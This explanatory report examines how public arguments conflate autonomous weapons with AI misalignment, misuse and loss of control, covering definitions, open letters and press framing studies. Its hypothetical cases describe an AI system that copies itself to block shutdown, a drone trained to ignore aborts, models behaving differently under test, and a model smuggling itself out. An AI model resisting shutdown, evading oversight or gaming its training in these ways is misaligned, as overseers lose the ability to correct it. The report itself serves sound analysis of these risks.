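# How autonomous weapons and misalignment get conflated in public arguments about AI

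## Which different problems are called "AI risk"?

"AI risk" is a loose name for the harms that AI could cause, and it covers problems that have little in common beyond the technology. Autonomous weapons, which armies buy deliberately, select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Misuse occurs when people use a working AI system for a harmful purpose. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend.

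Public arguments often mix these problems together. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the "conflation of distinct risk scenarios" in the debate over existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It finds that both the people who warn of that risk and the people who dismiss it use terms loosely.

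Specialists mostly work on the problems separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text and producing code. It sorts the risks into malicious use, which includes cyberattacks and biological weapons; malfunctions, which include loss of control; and systemic risks, such as disruption of the labour market. It has no heading for autonomous weapons. Lawyers who write about autonomous weapons can do so almost without mentioning general-purpose AI, because many of the weapons contain none.

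### Autonomous weapons

The two most influential definitions of an autonomous weapon, from the US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the humanitarian law of armed conflict, use almost the same wording. The Department's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers any weapon that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also explains how such a weapon works. After a person switches it on, its sensors measure heat, shape, movement or radar signals and compare them with a general "target profile", such as the signature of a type of military vehicle. A match triggers the attack, so the user cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

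Neither definition mentions intelligence, learning or goals. The ICRC states that the technology "may, but need not" include AI, and it counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. It excludes drones that only navigate by themselves and software that only advises people on targets. The Department of Defense's directive excludes mines and cyber capabilities. It also distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, from operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which pick their own targets but let an operator step in and stop them.

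Others define "autonomous weapon" differently. *When stigmatization does not work* (Solovyeva and Hynek, 2023) grades weapons by how much of an attack the machine carries out and by whether it follows a fixed script or adapts to its surroundings. It reserves the term for weapons that can pick out and attack people without following a script. That excludes landmines and Israel's Harpy, a drone that loiters until it detects an enemy radar and then dives on it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says the Harpy, a design from the early 1990s, arguably meets the Pentagon's definition. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would extend the term to software that assigns targets to fleets of drones.

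Just Security sensibly concludes from the case of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on what its owners choose to let it do, and not on hardware alone. After a UN report on the drone's use in Libya, some analysts concluded that it had attacked on its own. Its maker disputes this and says that a human operator performs the drone's strikes.

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

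Swoboda and colleagues describe an example of misuse from chemistry in which the danger came from an AI system working well. Researchers took a system built to design medicines and showed that it could instead generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines misuse more narrowly, as a user instructing the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. A company that builds a targeting system for an army intends the army to kill people with it, so deaths in ordinary combat are not misuse in this sense, even if the war is unjust. DeepMind's categories are designed around an AI laboratory's own hostile customers, and they have no obvious place for a weapon that works as its developer intended.

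Shah and colleagues define misalignment as an AI system "knowingly" causing harm against its developer's intent. Their example is a system that gives confident answers which survive human checking, even though it has information showing that they are wrong. They use "knowingly" broadly, to include even a bias that training has instilled as a kind of instinct. If the system lacks such information, they call the harm a mistake, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. Ordinary testing catches many mistakes, but it is a weaker defence against misalignment because a system can behave well under test and badly afterwards. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before.

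Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. For example, engineers would have lost control of an AI agent if it copied itself to outside servers before they switched it off and they could not find the copies. Official definitions differ in how severe the loss must be. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses a definition from Bengio's team that requires systems to be outside anyone's control, with recovery "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that people be losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". California law also uses the term. Yet *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that there is no common, clear definition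 in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries.

The table below compares the four terms.

| | Autonomous weapon | Misuse | Misalignment | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who intends the harm? | The armed force that uses it, against its enemies; harm to bystanders may be an accident | The user | No person | Usually no person |
| Does the system follow its instructions? | Yes, unless it malfunctions or misidentifies a target | Yes | No, or only to the letter | No; it no longer responds to correction |
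| How capable must it be? | Barely at all: a landmine qualifies for the ICRC | Capable enough to help the user | Modestly for small failures; at or above human level in most extinction scenarios | Capable enough to defeat its operators' efforts to stop it |
| How large could the harm be? | From one death to many, and more if a conflict escalates | From one fraud to mass death from a new pathogen | From a wrong answer to human extinction | Severe under the strictest definition, up to extinction |
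| Who could prevent it, and how? | States and commanders: treaties, limits on targets and areas, testing, supervision | Developers, police and states: restricted access, monitoring, criminal law | Developers: better oversight in training, testing, monitoring | Developers, operators and regulators: limits on what the system can reach, shutdown that works, incident plans |

The four columns describe different kinds of things. An autonomous weapon is an object, misuse is an act, misalignment is a fault and loss of control is a situation. A single event can therefore belong in several columns. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help smuggle it out of its developer's computers. Misalignment can lead to loss of control, but engineers who notice a badly trained system in time can retrain it or switch it off.

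### One drone strike, four explanations

In a hypothetical case, an army sends an armed drone over a contested town, and the drone destroys a white truck with four aid workers inside. That evening's headline is "AI drone kills aid workers", regardless of what happened in the command post.

Suppose (a) that the commander knew who was in the truck and ordered the strike. The drone did what it was ordered to do, so better sensors would not have saved anyone, and a drone more faithful to its commander would have carried out the order more reliably. The remedy is law, enforced through investigation and trial. The ICRC insists that the people who plan, decide on and execute attacks must judge whether they are lawful, and that they remain accountable for that judgement. A manufacturer could also build the drone to refuse targets with aid markings, if armies would buy it. A treaty against autonomous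 weapons would not cover this killing, because the commander picked the truck and the drone was therefore not acting as an autonomous weapon under either the American or the Red Cross definition.

In version (b), the commander had cleared the drone to attack enemy supply trucks, and its software identified the aid workers' truck as one. DeepMind's researchers would call this a mistake, and the Department of Defense calls it an unintended engagement. Testing under realistic conditions, including enemy deception, and tighter limits on use help, but prosecution does little good unless somebody ignored a known fault. The ICRC wants to confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians, restrict their targets and running time, and ban those that target people directly. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a rewrite of the Pentagon's directive, due by early September according to NOTUS's *The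 U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Senator Ruben Gallego's objection concerned this kind of failure. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger if a faster process shortened testing (Gallego, 2026).

A person who approves each strike might also have noticed the aid markings, but human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes leading a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that an enemy was approaching. Ramos authorised fire on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still wants people to make the lethal decision, with machines flagging contradictions in the evidence. The episode alone doesn't support that conclusion, because a human made the error. Ramos's argument depends on the further claim that close combat requires soldiers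 to interpret intent and context in ways software cannot.

Suppose (c) that the operator did see the markings and sent an abort in time, but the drone fired anyway. In simulated training, the software had earned points for every target destroyed and lost almost none for ignoring an abort, so training strengthened whatever behaviour finished the attack. This is misalignment, even though the machine has no general intelligence and doesn't understand what an aid worker is. A human supervisor made the right decision but couldn't stop the attack. Engineers could fix the fault by making the penalty for ignoring an abort larger than the reward for any kill, and by testing aborts as rigorously as aim. They could also route the abort through a separate circuit that disarms the weapon regardless of what the trained software does. The US Department of Defense already requires the ability to deactivate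 systems that show unintended behaviour, and tests to show that engineers can reprogram them quickly.

Version (d) involves a different kind of machine, a general-purpose AI system that the army has put in charge of the whole fleet. Officers notice that it is misjudging the town and order a shutdown. The system has already copied itself elsewhere and blocks the order, and the truck is hit two hours later. Swoboda and colleagues explain the reasoning behind this fear. A system can reach almost any final goal more easily if it keeps running, so a capable system may come to protect its own operation. The separate circuit from version (c) may fail here because the system could find a way around it. Most of the work has to be done earlier, by training the system to accept correction and limiting what it can access. Shah and colleagues recommend treating a possibly misaligned model as an untrusted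 insider, with restricted access and constant monitoring. Keeping such a system away from weapons would have saved the people in the truck, but it would not have removed the resistance to shutdown, which would be just as dangerous in a system that ran a power grid.

### Two meanings of "autonomy" and "control"

Part of the confusion comes from the word "autonomy." In weapons law, a weapon is autonomous if no person takes part in selecting and attacking the target. A landmine therefore counts as autonomous, while a drone that flies itself to a target chosen by its pilot does not. AI researchers use the word for the ability to carry out long tasks without help, which a landmine lacks entirely. Bengio and colleagues, for example, list "autonomous operation" beside mathematics and coding among the things that AI systems have become better at.

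"Control" is a more misleading term. In weapons law, it means a person's power to determine what gets hit, where and when. The ICRC speaks of a loss of human control because the user of an autonomous weapon no longer knows these things after switching it on. This loss occurs even when the weapon works perfectly, so the remedies are limits on use. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* describes a 2020 scheme from the ICRC and a Stockholm peace research institute that starts with restrictions, such as on the type of target, and also requires users to understand the weapon and the place where they use it.

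Diplomats sum this up as "meaningful human control", the demand that a person understand, supervise and answer for each use of force. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that 42 states backed the phrase in September 2025. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that this wording was deliberately vague because the right level varies with the setting.

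In alignment research, control means the power to correct or stop a system that may be working against its operators. "AI control" also names a narrower research programme, which Shah and colleagues describe as limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned. Soldiers who lay a minefield lose control in the ICRC's sense, although the mines do nothing to prevent engineers from clearing them. An AI agent that evades shutdown inside a bank is out of control in the alignment sense, even though no weapon is involved.

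Both senses of "AI risk" include the concern that people may be unable to stop or correct a system. Trump's June 2026 memorandum, as CSIS describes it, requires "controllability" of military AI, meaning the ability to monitor a system's results and take corrective action. The same requirement could come from alignment research, which is one reason to expect that some links between the two problems are sound.

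### A test for conflation

Conflation means using a claim about one AI problem to support a conclusion about another without an argument that connects them. An invented example is "Drones already choose whom to kill, so AI will soon escape our control." The premise is about target selection, the conclusion is about AI resisting correction, and nothing in the sentence links the two. If the speaker added that armies will hand their drones to general-purpose systems that nobody can reliably align, the argument might still be wrong, but it would no longer be a conflation, and critics could check the added claim. A conflated argument can still have a true conclusion, and mentioning two problems in one speech is not in itself conflation.

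One kind of conflation relies on the double meanings of "autonomy" and "control". Someone who argues that governments are dealing with loss of control over AI, because dozens of them have endorsed human control over weapons, is using "control" in two different senses.

Shared imagery can also conflate autonomous weapons with misalignment. In the *Terminator* films, the machine is both a weapon and a rebel. An editor who puts its face above an article on target-recognition software suggests that the software might turn on its makers, without anyone having to argue for it. Solovyeva and Hynek argue that such imagery, in the campaign to ban what activists call "killer robots", has distorted the public's idea of the weapons and made the call for a ban easier to dismiss.

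A list of AI risks becomes a conflation when evidence for one risk is used to support them all. For example, someone might list armed drones, engineered plagues and rogue superintelligence as threats from AI, then argue that the danger is not speculative because the drones already exist. Swoboda and colleagues criticise a milder habit in Joy Buolamwini's book *Unmasking AI*, which in their reading moves from lethal weapons to individual deaths to structural violence without marking the differences. That is untidy, but it is a conflation only if a conclusion depends on ignoring those differences. Swoboda and colleagues' own scheme groups accidents and misuse in one pathway to extinction, whereas DeepMind's researchers separate them because blocking a hostile user and catching an error take different work.

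Conflating problems because they seem to share a remedy is the hardest kind of conflation to spot, because the remedy usually does work for at least one of them. Human approval of each strike might have saved the aid workers in version (b), but not in version (a), where the human was the culprit. Alignment has the same limit. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a powerful system that does what people want is also useful to people who want something terrible. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle, and they look to robustness, AI control and good governance to guard against misuse. On their account, a politician who promises to make AI safe by aligning it is addressing misalignment but may be making misuse more likely.

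## How did autonomous weapons and misalignment come to share words and images?

The plot of James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984) is about misalignment, but the film mostly shows a weapon. The US military hands its defences to a computer network, Skynet, which begins to treat all people as a threat, not only the enemy, and starts a nuclear war to exterminate them. Skynet builds machines to hunt the survivors and sends one of these machines, a humanoid killer played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, back in time to murder the mother of the future resistance leader.

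The 1984 film The Terminator features both a misaligned AI and an autonomous weapon. Skynet is misaligned because it starts a war that nobody who built it wanted. The robot played by Arnold Schwarzenegger is an autonomous weapon that obeys Skynet perfectly, pursuing its assigned target until it is destroyed. Skynet never appears on screen, and the film covers its rebellion in a few lines of dialogue, so an editor who wants a picture of AI escaping human control ends up with a picture of a weapon.

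The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* credits the series with shaping the public's idea of AI gone astray for almost 40 years. US defence officials use the same films to explain what military AI is for, which may draw attention away from duller uses, such as data analysis, that could matter sooner. In *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Bareis and Bächle suggest that fiction has this influence because definitions of autonomous weapons leave open which machines they cover, so people imagine the rest. In their view, weapons wholly beyond human control are still mostly a concept.

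### A campaign against "killer robots"

Journalists were using *The Terminator* to report on real weapons by 2007, six years before the campaign against those weapons began. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, gives the date in *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014). The scientists who raised the alarm in those years had a different worry. Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics, told reporters in 2008 that autonomous robots could not tell combatants from non-combatants, as the laws of war require. Sharkey co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of scientists and philosophers, which asked established disarmament groups for help. The groups refused because, according to Carpenter, they feared that people would dismiss the issue as science fiction or accuse them of whipping up Hollywood fears.

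By 2012 some of them had changed their minds. That October, Human Rights Watch, Sharkey's committee and five other groups founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to its *Campaigner's Kit*. They launched it publicly in April 2013. In between, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*. The report called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which no army yet had, and based its case mainly on humanitarian law.

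The campaign's arguments had little to do with Skynet. Its lawyers argue that a machine cannot judge whether the expected harm to civilians outweighs a military gain, and that courts would struggle to hold anyone responsible for its errors. Sharkey adds in the kit that the weapons would suit dictators, because soldiers can refuse to fire on their own people, while machines would follow their programming. The fear here is that machines will obey their owners too readily, not that they will turn on them. Sharkey also warns that rival swarms could interact unpredictably and start a war before people had time to react. This is closer to the film, but the machines still have no goals of their own.

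The campaign still put "killer robots" in its name. Marc Garlasco, a veteran disarmament campaigner, described this as making armour out of an insult, by mentioning science fiction first to get it out of the way and then turning to the real world.

*Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter's study of how science fiction bears on policy, draws on interviews with leading campaigners and observation of them at key events. Carpenter's shorter article for Good Authority describes how campaigners used "killer robots" in press releases because, they said, ordinary people would understand it. With governments and military lawyers, they talked about fully autonomous weapons, proportionality and meaningful human control. They also chose a friendly robot mascot, David Wreckham, and a logo of gears and crosshairs to weaken the association with Hollywood.

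In May 2014, experts and diplomats discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which became the main forum for talks on them. Carpenter reports that no campaigner invoked *The Terminator* or *RoboCop* from the floor. The speakers who brought up science fiction did so to discredit the campaign. One expert, Nils Melzer, opened a slideshow with an image from *Terminator 2* and promised to be objective instead of "demonizing" the weapons. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who argues that such weapons could behave more ethically than soldiers, accused the campaign of "pathos" and "hype". The press illustrated its coverage with stills from both films. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, replied that its first press release had disowned the Terminator, and that silly headlines showed only that the media had not grown up on the issue.

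Carpenter's account is sympathetic to campaigners, and a little too lenient. Much of it rests on their own explanations. Carpenter points out that news editors, not authors, usually choose the headlines and pictures for opinion pieces. But the bibliography of the 2016 study lists two pieces by Wareham from early 2014 whose titles were not chosen by newspaper editors. "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" appeared on the campaign's own website, and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" appeared on that of Human Rights Watch. Campaigners sometimes used the films in their publicity, even though they kept them out of their arguments.

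### Two open letters in 2015

Through 2014, the two problems had pictures and a nickname in common. In January 2015, they also began to involve some of the same people. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new non-profit that works to reduce existential risks, held a private conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico and invited Heather Roff, a member of Sharkey's committee, to speak about autonomous weapons. On 11 January, FLI released an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

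The letter recommends research to make AI "robust and beneficial", so that AI systems do what people want, and it mentions neither weapons nor extinction. Its wording was broad enough that both Yann LeCun, later a prominent sceptic about existential risk, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, signed it.

Autonomous weapons came up in an attachment, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015). It discusses them under short-term questions of law and ethics, such as whether they could comply with humanitarian law and whether a ban could define autonomy precisely enough to be enforced. It discusses misalignment in a separate, long-term part, which recommends research on systems that will not try to avoid being switched off.

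The attachment treats the two problems separately, except that it uses the phrase "meaningful human control" for both. The drafters first use the phrase as diplomats do, asking how to define it for weapons. A few pages later they write that very capable AI systems may make it harder to maintain "meaningful human control", and there they mean control over a machine that resists shutdown. This is not conflation, because they draw no conclusion about one problem from the other. But Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded FLI, had used the same phrase for both problems and were about to become leading voices on both.

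Reporters mostly skipped the attachment. CNET's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015) opened with a supercomputer that could enslave humanity. BBC News' *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* included a clip of Stephen Hawking warning that AI would supersede people. The news agency AFP read further. Its article *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) listed in one sentence weapons that might kill indiscriminately, liability for self-driving cars and loss of control over AI, as concerns that the signatories wanted researchers to study.

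Some of the people behind the letter objected to the coverage within days. In Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Bart Selman, a Cornel computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, said it was partly meant to calm alarm about superintelligence and draw attention to nearer problems, such as privacy. He said an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, another FLI co-founder, was alarmed that coverage had focused almost entirely on superintelligence. The magazine accused other journalists of lying, then had to add an update. Elon Musk, the letter's best-known signatory, had just given FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, while talking about scenarios in which civilisation never recovers. Reporters had exaggerated the letter, but Musk did hold such fears.

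The weapons campaigners benefited from the connection and seem to have known it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* welcomed the inclusion of autonomous weapons among the research priorities, quoted the passages on meaningful human control, and regretted that few journalists had reviewed the document seriously. Others used the weapons issue to draw attention away from superintelligence. The World Economic Forum's *What risks does artificial intelligence pose?* (2015), by an AI researcher, played down the long-term danger and said the proposed weapons ban did need attention soon.

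A letter about weapons alone followed six months later. It was Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015), and Tegmark acknowledged in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) that FLI helped to organise it. Russell and Toby Walsh, an Australian professor of AI, announced it on 28 July at the main international AI conference, in Buenos Aires. About 3,000 AI and robotics researchers and some 17,000 other people signed it.

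The signatories of the weapons letter, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) reproduced in full, feared an arms race that would make autonomous weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough to reach terrorists, dictators and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing. They were worried that people would use working weapons for terrible purposes, and nothing in the letter concerns a machine that disobeys. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, in the sense diplomats give that phrase. They also gave a professional reason for the ban, which was that if AI became known for killing people, a public backlash could curtail the field's future benefits.

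The two letters share few arguments but several prominent signatories. Of the 14 notable signatories listed in the campaign's copy of the weapons letter, eight were also on FLI's list of prominent signatories in January: Russell, Walsh, Musk, Hawking, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Skype's co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Francesca Rossi, who presided over the conference's parent organisation. Tegmark also signed both letters. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge announced the research letter in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) and the weapons letter in *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015), each time noting that its own founders and advisers were among the signatories.

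Much of the mixing of the issues came from these names. Musk and Hawking sat on FLI's scientific advisory board, and TechCentral.ie's *Science and tech giants warn of perils of AI* reminded readers in January that Musk considered AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". A reporter who looked in July for background on either man's views about AI would have found warnings about the end of humanity, and nothing about the price of drones. The article in which the organisers' side released the weapons letter, The Conversation's *Open letter we must stop killer robots before they are built* (2015), also recalled earlier warnings about AI from Musk, Hawking and Wozniak before asking for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.

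*Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (Pattillo, 2015), a list of 1,821 articles compiled by a Human Rights Watch intern, notes how much of the attention to the letter urging a ban on autonomous weapons went to its famous signatories. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) made the same observation and responded by naming ten women who had signed, most of them professors whom few newspapers had mentioned. The Guardian's *Musk, Wozniak and Hawking Urge Ban on Warfare AI and Autonomous Weapons* (Gibbs, 2015) reported the letter under a still from a *Terminator* film. The caption described the weapons "as depicted within the Terminator sci-fi franchise", although the letter had given armed quadcopters as its example.

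Walsh spent years correcting the comparison with *Terminator*. "We are not talking about Terminator," he says in Intagliata's *Should Robots Have a License to Kill?*, a Scientific American podcast, but about much simpler technologies that armies are already developing. The US television programme Inside Edition still made the comparison in October 2019, when it headlined an item *The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Wants to Keep 'Terminator' From Happening*.

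### Company leaders and "Slaughterbots"

In August 2017, the founders and chief executives of about 100 AI and robotics companies from 26 countries, including Musk and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman, urged the UN to act against autonomous weapons. They repeated the warning about an arms race and added that the weapons would allow wars at "timescales faster than humans can comprehend". This claim is still about weapons that work as designed, but it comes closer than anything in the 2015 weapons letter to the idea of machines outpacing people. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI August 2017 Newsletter* (2017) carried the news together with a podcast in which Tegmark discussed what happens when machines surpass people at every task. Both items were accurate, but a subscriber could easily have taken them for parts of the same story.

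That November, Russell and FLI released the short film *Slaughterbots*, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots screened it at the CCW talks in Geneva. It opens with a company chief on a stage, demonstrating a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, flies at it and fires an explosive charge into the skull. News bulletins then report that swarms of drones have killed US senators from one party and student activists at universities around the world, and nobody can establish who sent the swarms. At the end, Russell speaks to the camera as an AI researcher and asks viewers to help stop this future.

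In *Slaughterbots*, people use autonomous drones to kill, which this report classes as misuse. Every drone does what its user wants, and the film's point depends on that. The film also replaced the humanoid robot with something engineers could plausibly build, a change campaigners had wanted for years. But it came from an organisation known for warning about superintelligence, and its presenter was one of the best-known academics working on misalignment.

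The main expert objection was about proliferation and air defence. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had helped to write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, argued in *IEEE Spectrum* that governments were unlikely to mass-produce such drones and so make them available to terrorists, and that defences against them existed. Russell, Tegmark and two colleagues disputed both points in the same magazine, but neither side thought that the drones would rebel.

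The Future of Life Institute did connect weapons with loss of control in its undated explainer *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, which calls the weapons "slaughterbots". The explainer describes the two scenarios it says experts consider most likely. In the first, someone programs an AI to do something devastating, as with autonomous weapons. In the second, someone gives an AI a beneficial task and it finds a destructive way to carry it out. The explainer links the two by arguing that armies would design their weapons to be hard to switch off, so that an enemy could not disable them, and that people might therefore lose control of a war between such machines. Critics can examine that argument, so it does not meet the test for conflation.

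A later sentence in the explainer uses autonomous weapons as evidence for a claim that only the misalignment example supports. After a box on autonomous weapons, it says that "these examples" illustrate why "the concern about advanced AI isn't malevolence but competence". This is true of the misaligned system, but the danger described in the weapons scenario is mass killing by "the wrong person", and malevolence is most of that problem.

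The same explainer criticises journalists who illustrate articles with armed, red-eyed robots, since a misaligned superintelligence would need only an internet connection to do harm. FLI's staff have made this complaint for years. Hilden, in *How new science fiction could help us improve AI*, calls the Terminator their "persistent foe". The complaint is fair, because the image misrepresents both the cheap drones in FLI's weapons work and the bodiless software in its misalignment work. But FLI campaigns on both issues with many of the same spokespeople, which makes it easier for editors to confuse the two.

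### From extinction to red lines

After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, superintelligence no longer had to be linked to weapons to make front-page news. FLI's open letter of March 2023 called on AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and raised the prospect of losing control of civilisation. Russell, Musk, Wozniak and Tallinn all signed. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis, Russell, Tegmark and Tallinn, who had all signed both 2015 letters, signed the statement, as did the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

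The sentence leaves out how AI would cause extinction, so people with different fears could sign it, and reporters were left to supply the mechanism. Many turned to the center's website, which listed weaponisation first, then went on to risks such as deception and power-seeking by AI systems. The first example in the BBC's story was that people could use drug-discovery tools to make chemical weapons. A reader could finish the article believing that the signatories mainly feared misuse or mainly feared an AI rebellion, and the statement would fit either belief.

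People had already used the comparison with nuclear war for both causes. The 2015 weapons letter called autonomous weapons the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. In *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the philosopher Peter Asaro, a co-founder of Sharkey's committee, tied that letter to the 70th anniversary of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Musk had made the same comparison for AI in general. This is grafting, which means attaching a new cause to an established fear, norm or story to give the cause urgency. Because people grafted both causes onto nuclear weapons, the two came to sound alike even when nobody compared them with each other.

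Recent appeals differ in how many issues they combine. In February 2024, FLI and The Elders, a group of former world leaders, asked governments in a single letter to act on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and "ungoverned AI". FLI's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 134,000 signatures by FLI's count, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The statement makes no demand about weapons.

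The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* deliberately puts the two problems side by side. The Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, and more than 200 prominent people backed its request that governments agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. Russell's research centre at Berkeley was one of the three organisers. Their examples of possible red lines include bans on autonomous weapons that kill without meaningful human control and on AI systems that nobody can shut down immediately once meaningful human control over them is lost. The organisers class the weapons under uses of AI and the shutdown rule under the behaviour of AI systems. This division is clearer than in most earlier appeals, but the call still uses the phrase "meaningful human control" for both problems, as the research document of January 2015 did.

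## How do news stories and public debates mix the problems?

Misleading headlines about AI weapons are easy to find, but it is much harder to measure how common they are. Researchers who count news stories must first decide which words or categories belong to which problem. In two large studies, those decisions did not clearly separate weapons from misalignment.

### Counting "killer robots"

In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counted how often the American press used four frames for AI. A frame is a recurring way of presenting an issue that defines the problem and identifies who or what is to blame. The researchers searched 7.9 million articles from 2012 to 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI, of which only 3,207 used any of the four frames. The most common frame, with 1,702 uses, was "AI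 Competition", which presents AI as a race between countries or companies. "World Without Work" had 688 uses, "Economic Gold Rush" 670 and "Killer Robots" 480.

The "Killer Robots" frame peaked as a share of AI articles in 2015, the year of the two open letters, when it was almost as common as the competition frame. By 2020 it was the rarest of the four frames, at 0.2%. Imbrie and colleagues suggested that early concerns about military AI might have become less prominent, at least for the time being.

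The frame's share fell even though it had 96 uses in 2020, twice its yearly average from 2012 to 2019. The total number of AI articles had grown much faster, and the study's percentages imply that over 40% of them dated from 2020 alone. Three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied 43% of the AI articles over the whole period, and companies announcing products have little reason to mention killer robots. Some of the decline may therefore reflect more press releases rather than less interest among journalists.

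The search terms are a bigger problem. Imbrie and colleagues define the frame as being about autonomous weapons. They counted an article if it mentioned AI along with any term from a list. Most of the terms, such as "autonomous weapons", "slaughterbots" and "laws of war", fit that definition, but the list also included "existential risk", "threat to humanity", "human control" and "autonomy". They also counted articles in which "ban" or "prohibition" appeared near a mention of AI.

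An article about Stephen Hawking's fear of superintelligence could count as a "Killer Robots" article if it used the phrase "existential risk", even if it never mentioned a weapon. A story about self-driving cars could count because it used the word "autonomy", and one about a city's ban on AI facial recognition because it used "ban". The total of 480 therefore combines articles about autonomous weapons with an unknown number about misalignment or other subjects.

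This makes the 2015 peak hard to interpret. Imbrie and colleagues note that it coincided with heavy publicity work by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. But the open letter of January 2015, which barely touched on weapons, had led to many stories about superintelligence, and the search would have picked up any that used the listed phrases. "Killer Robots" articles named Elon Musk more often than anyone else, but he had spoken out on both weapons and superintelligence, so either subject could explain why. Non-governmental organisations, including the campaign itself, made up only 4.6% of the organisations named in these articles, compared with 31.5% for AI companies.

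The search also missed articles. Imbrie and colleagues read a sample of 250 AI articles to see why so few contained a frame, and found "only six" that the search should have caught. The search found no frame in more than 122,000 articles, so at the same rate it would have missed about 2,900, nearly as many as it found. A sample of 250 is too small for a precise estimate, but it is enough to show that the counts are rough.

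The researchers left "terminator" off the list because it brought in too many irrelevant articles, but they report that the word appeared in 71 of the 480 articles, or about one in seven. That is fewer than campaigners' complaints about the film might suggest, but a text search cannot detect images, such as a photograph of a red-eyed robot at the top of the page.

This count includes articles about topics other than military AI, so anyone who uses it to claim that concern about military AI has faded is conflating the problems.

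### Two officers and their headlines

One of the study's examples of the frame is a 2017 CNN headline, "US general warns of out-of-control killer robots". The general was Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the American military. He had told a Senate hearing that the armed forces should keep the ethical rules of war, or they might unleash "a set of robots that we don't know how to control".

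The headline is close to what Selva said, but his use of "control" was ambiguous, and CNN's editors chose the more alarming reading. If Selva meant "control" as weapons lawyers do, the argument is sound, because the rules of war forbid commanders to use weapons they cannot direct at lawful targets. An "out-of-control" robot sounds more like one that has stopped obeying. Rules for commanders might stop one from deploying such a machine, but they would do little to restrain it afterward.

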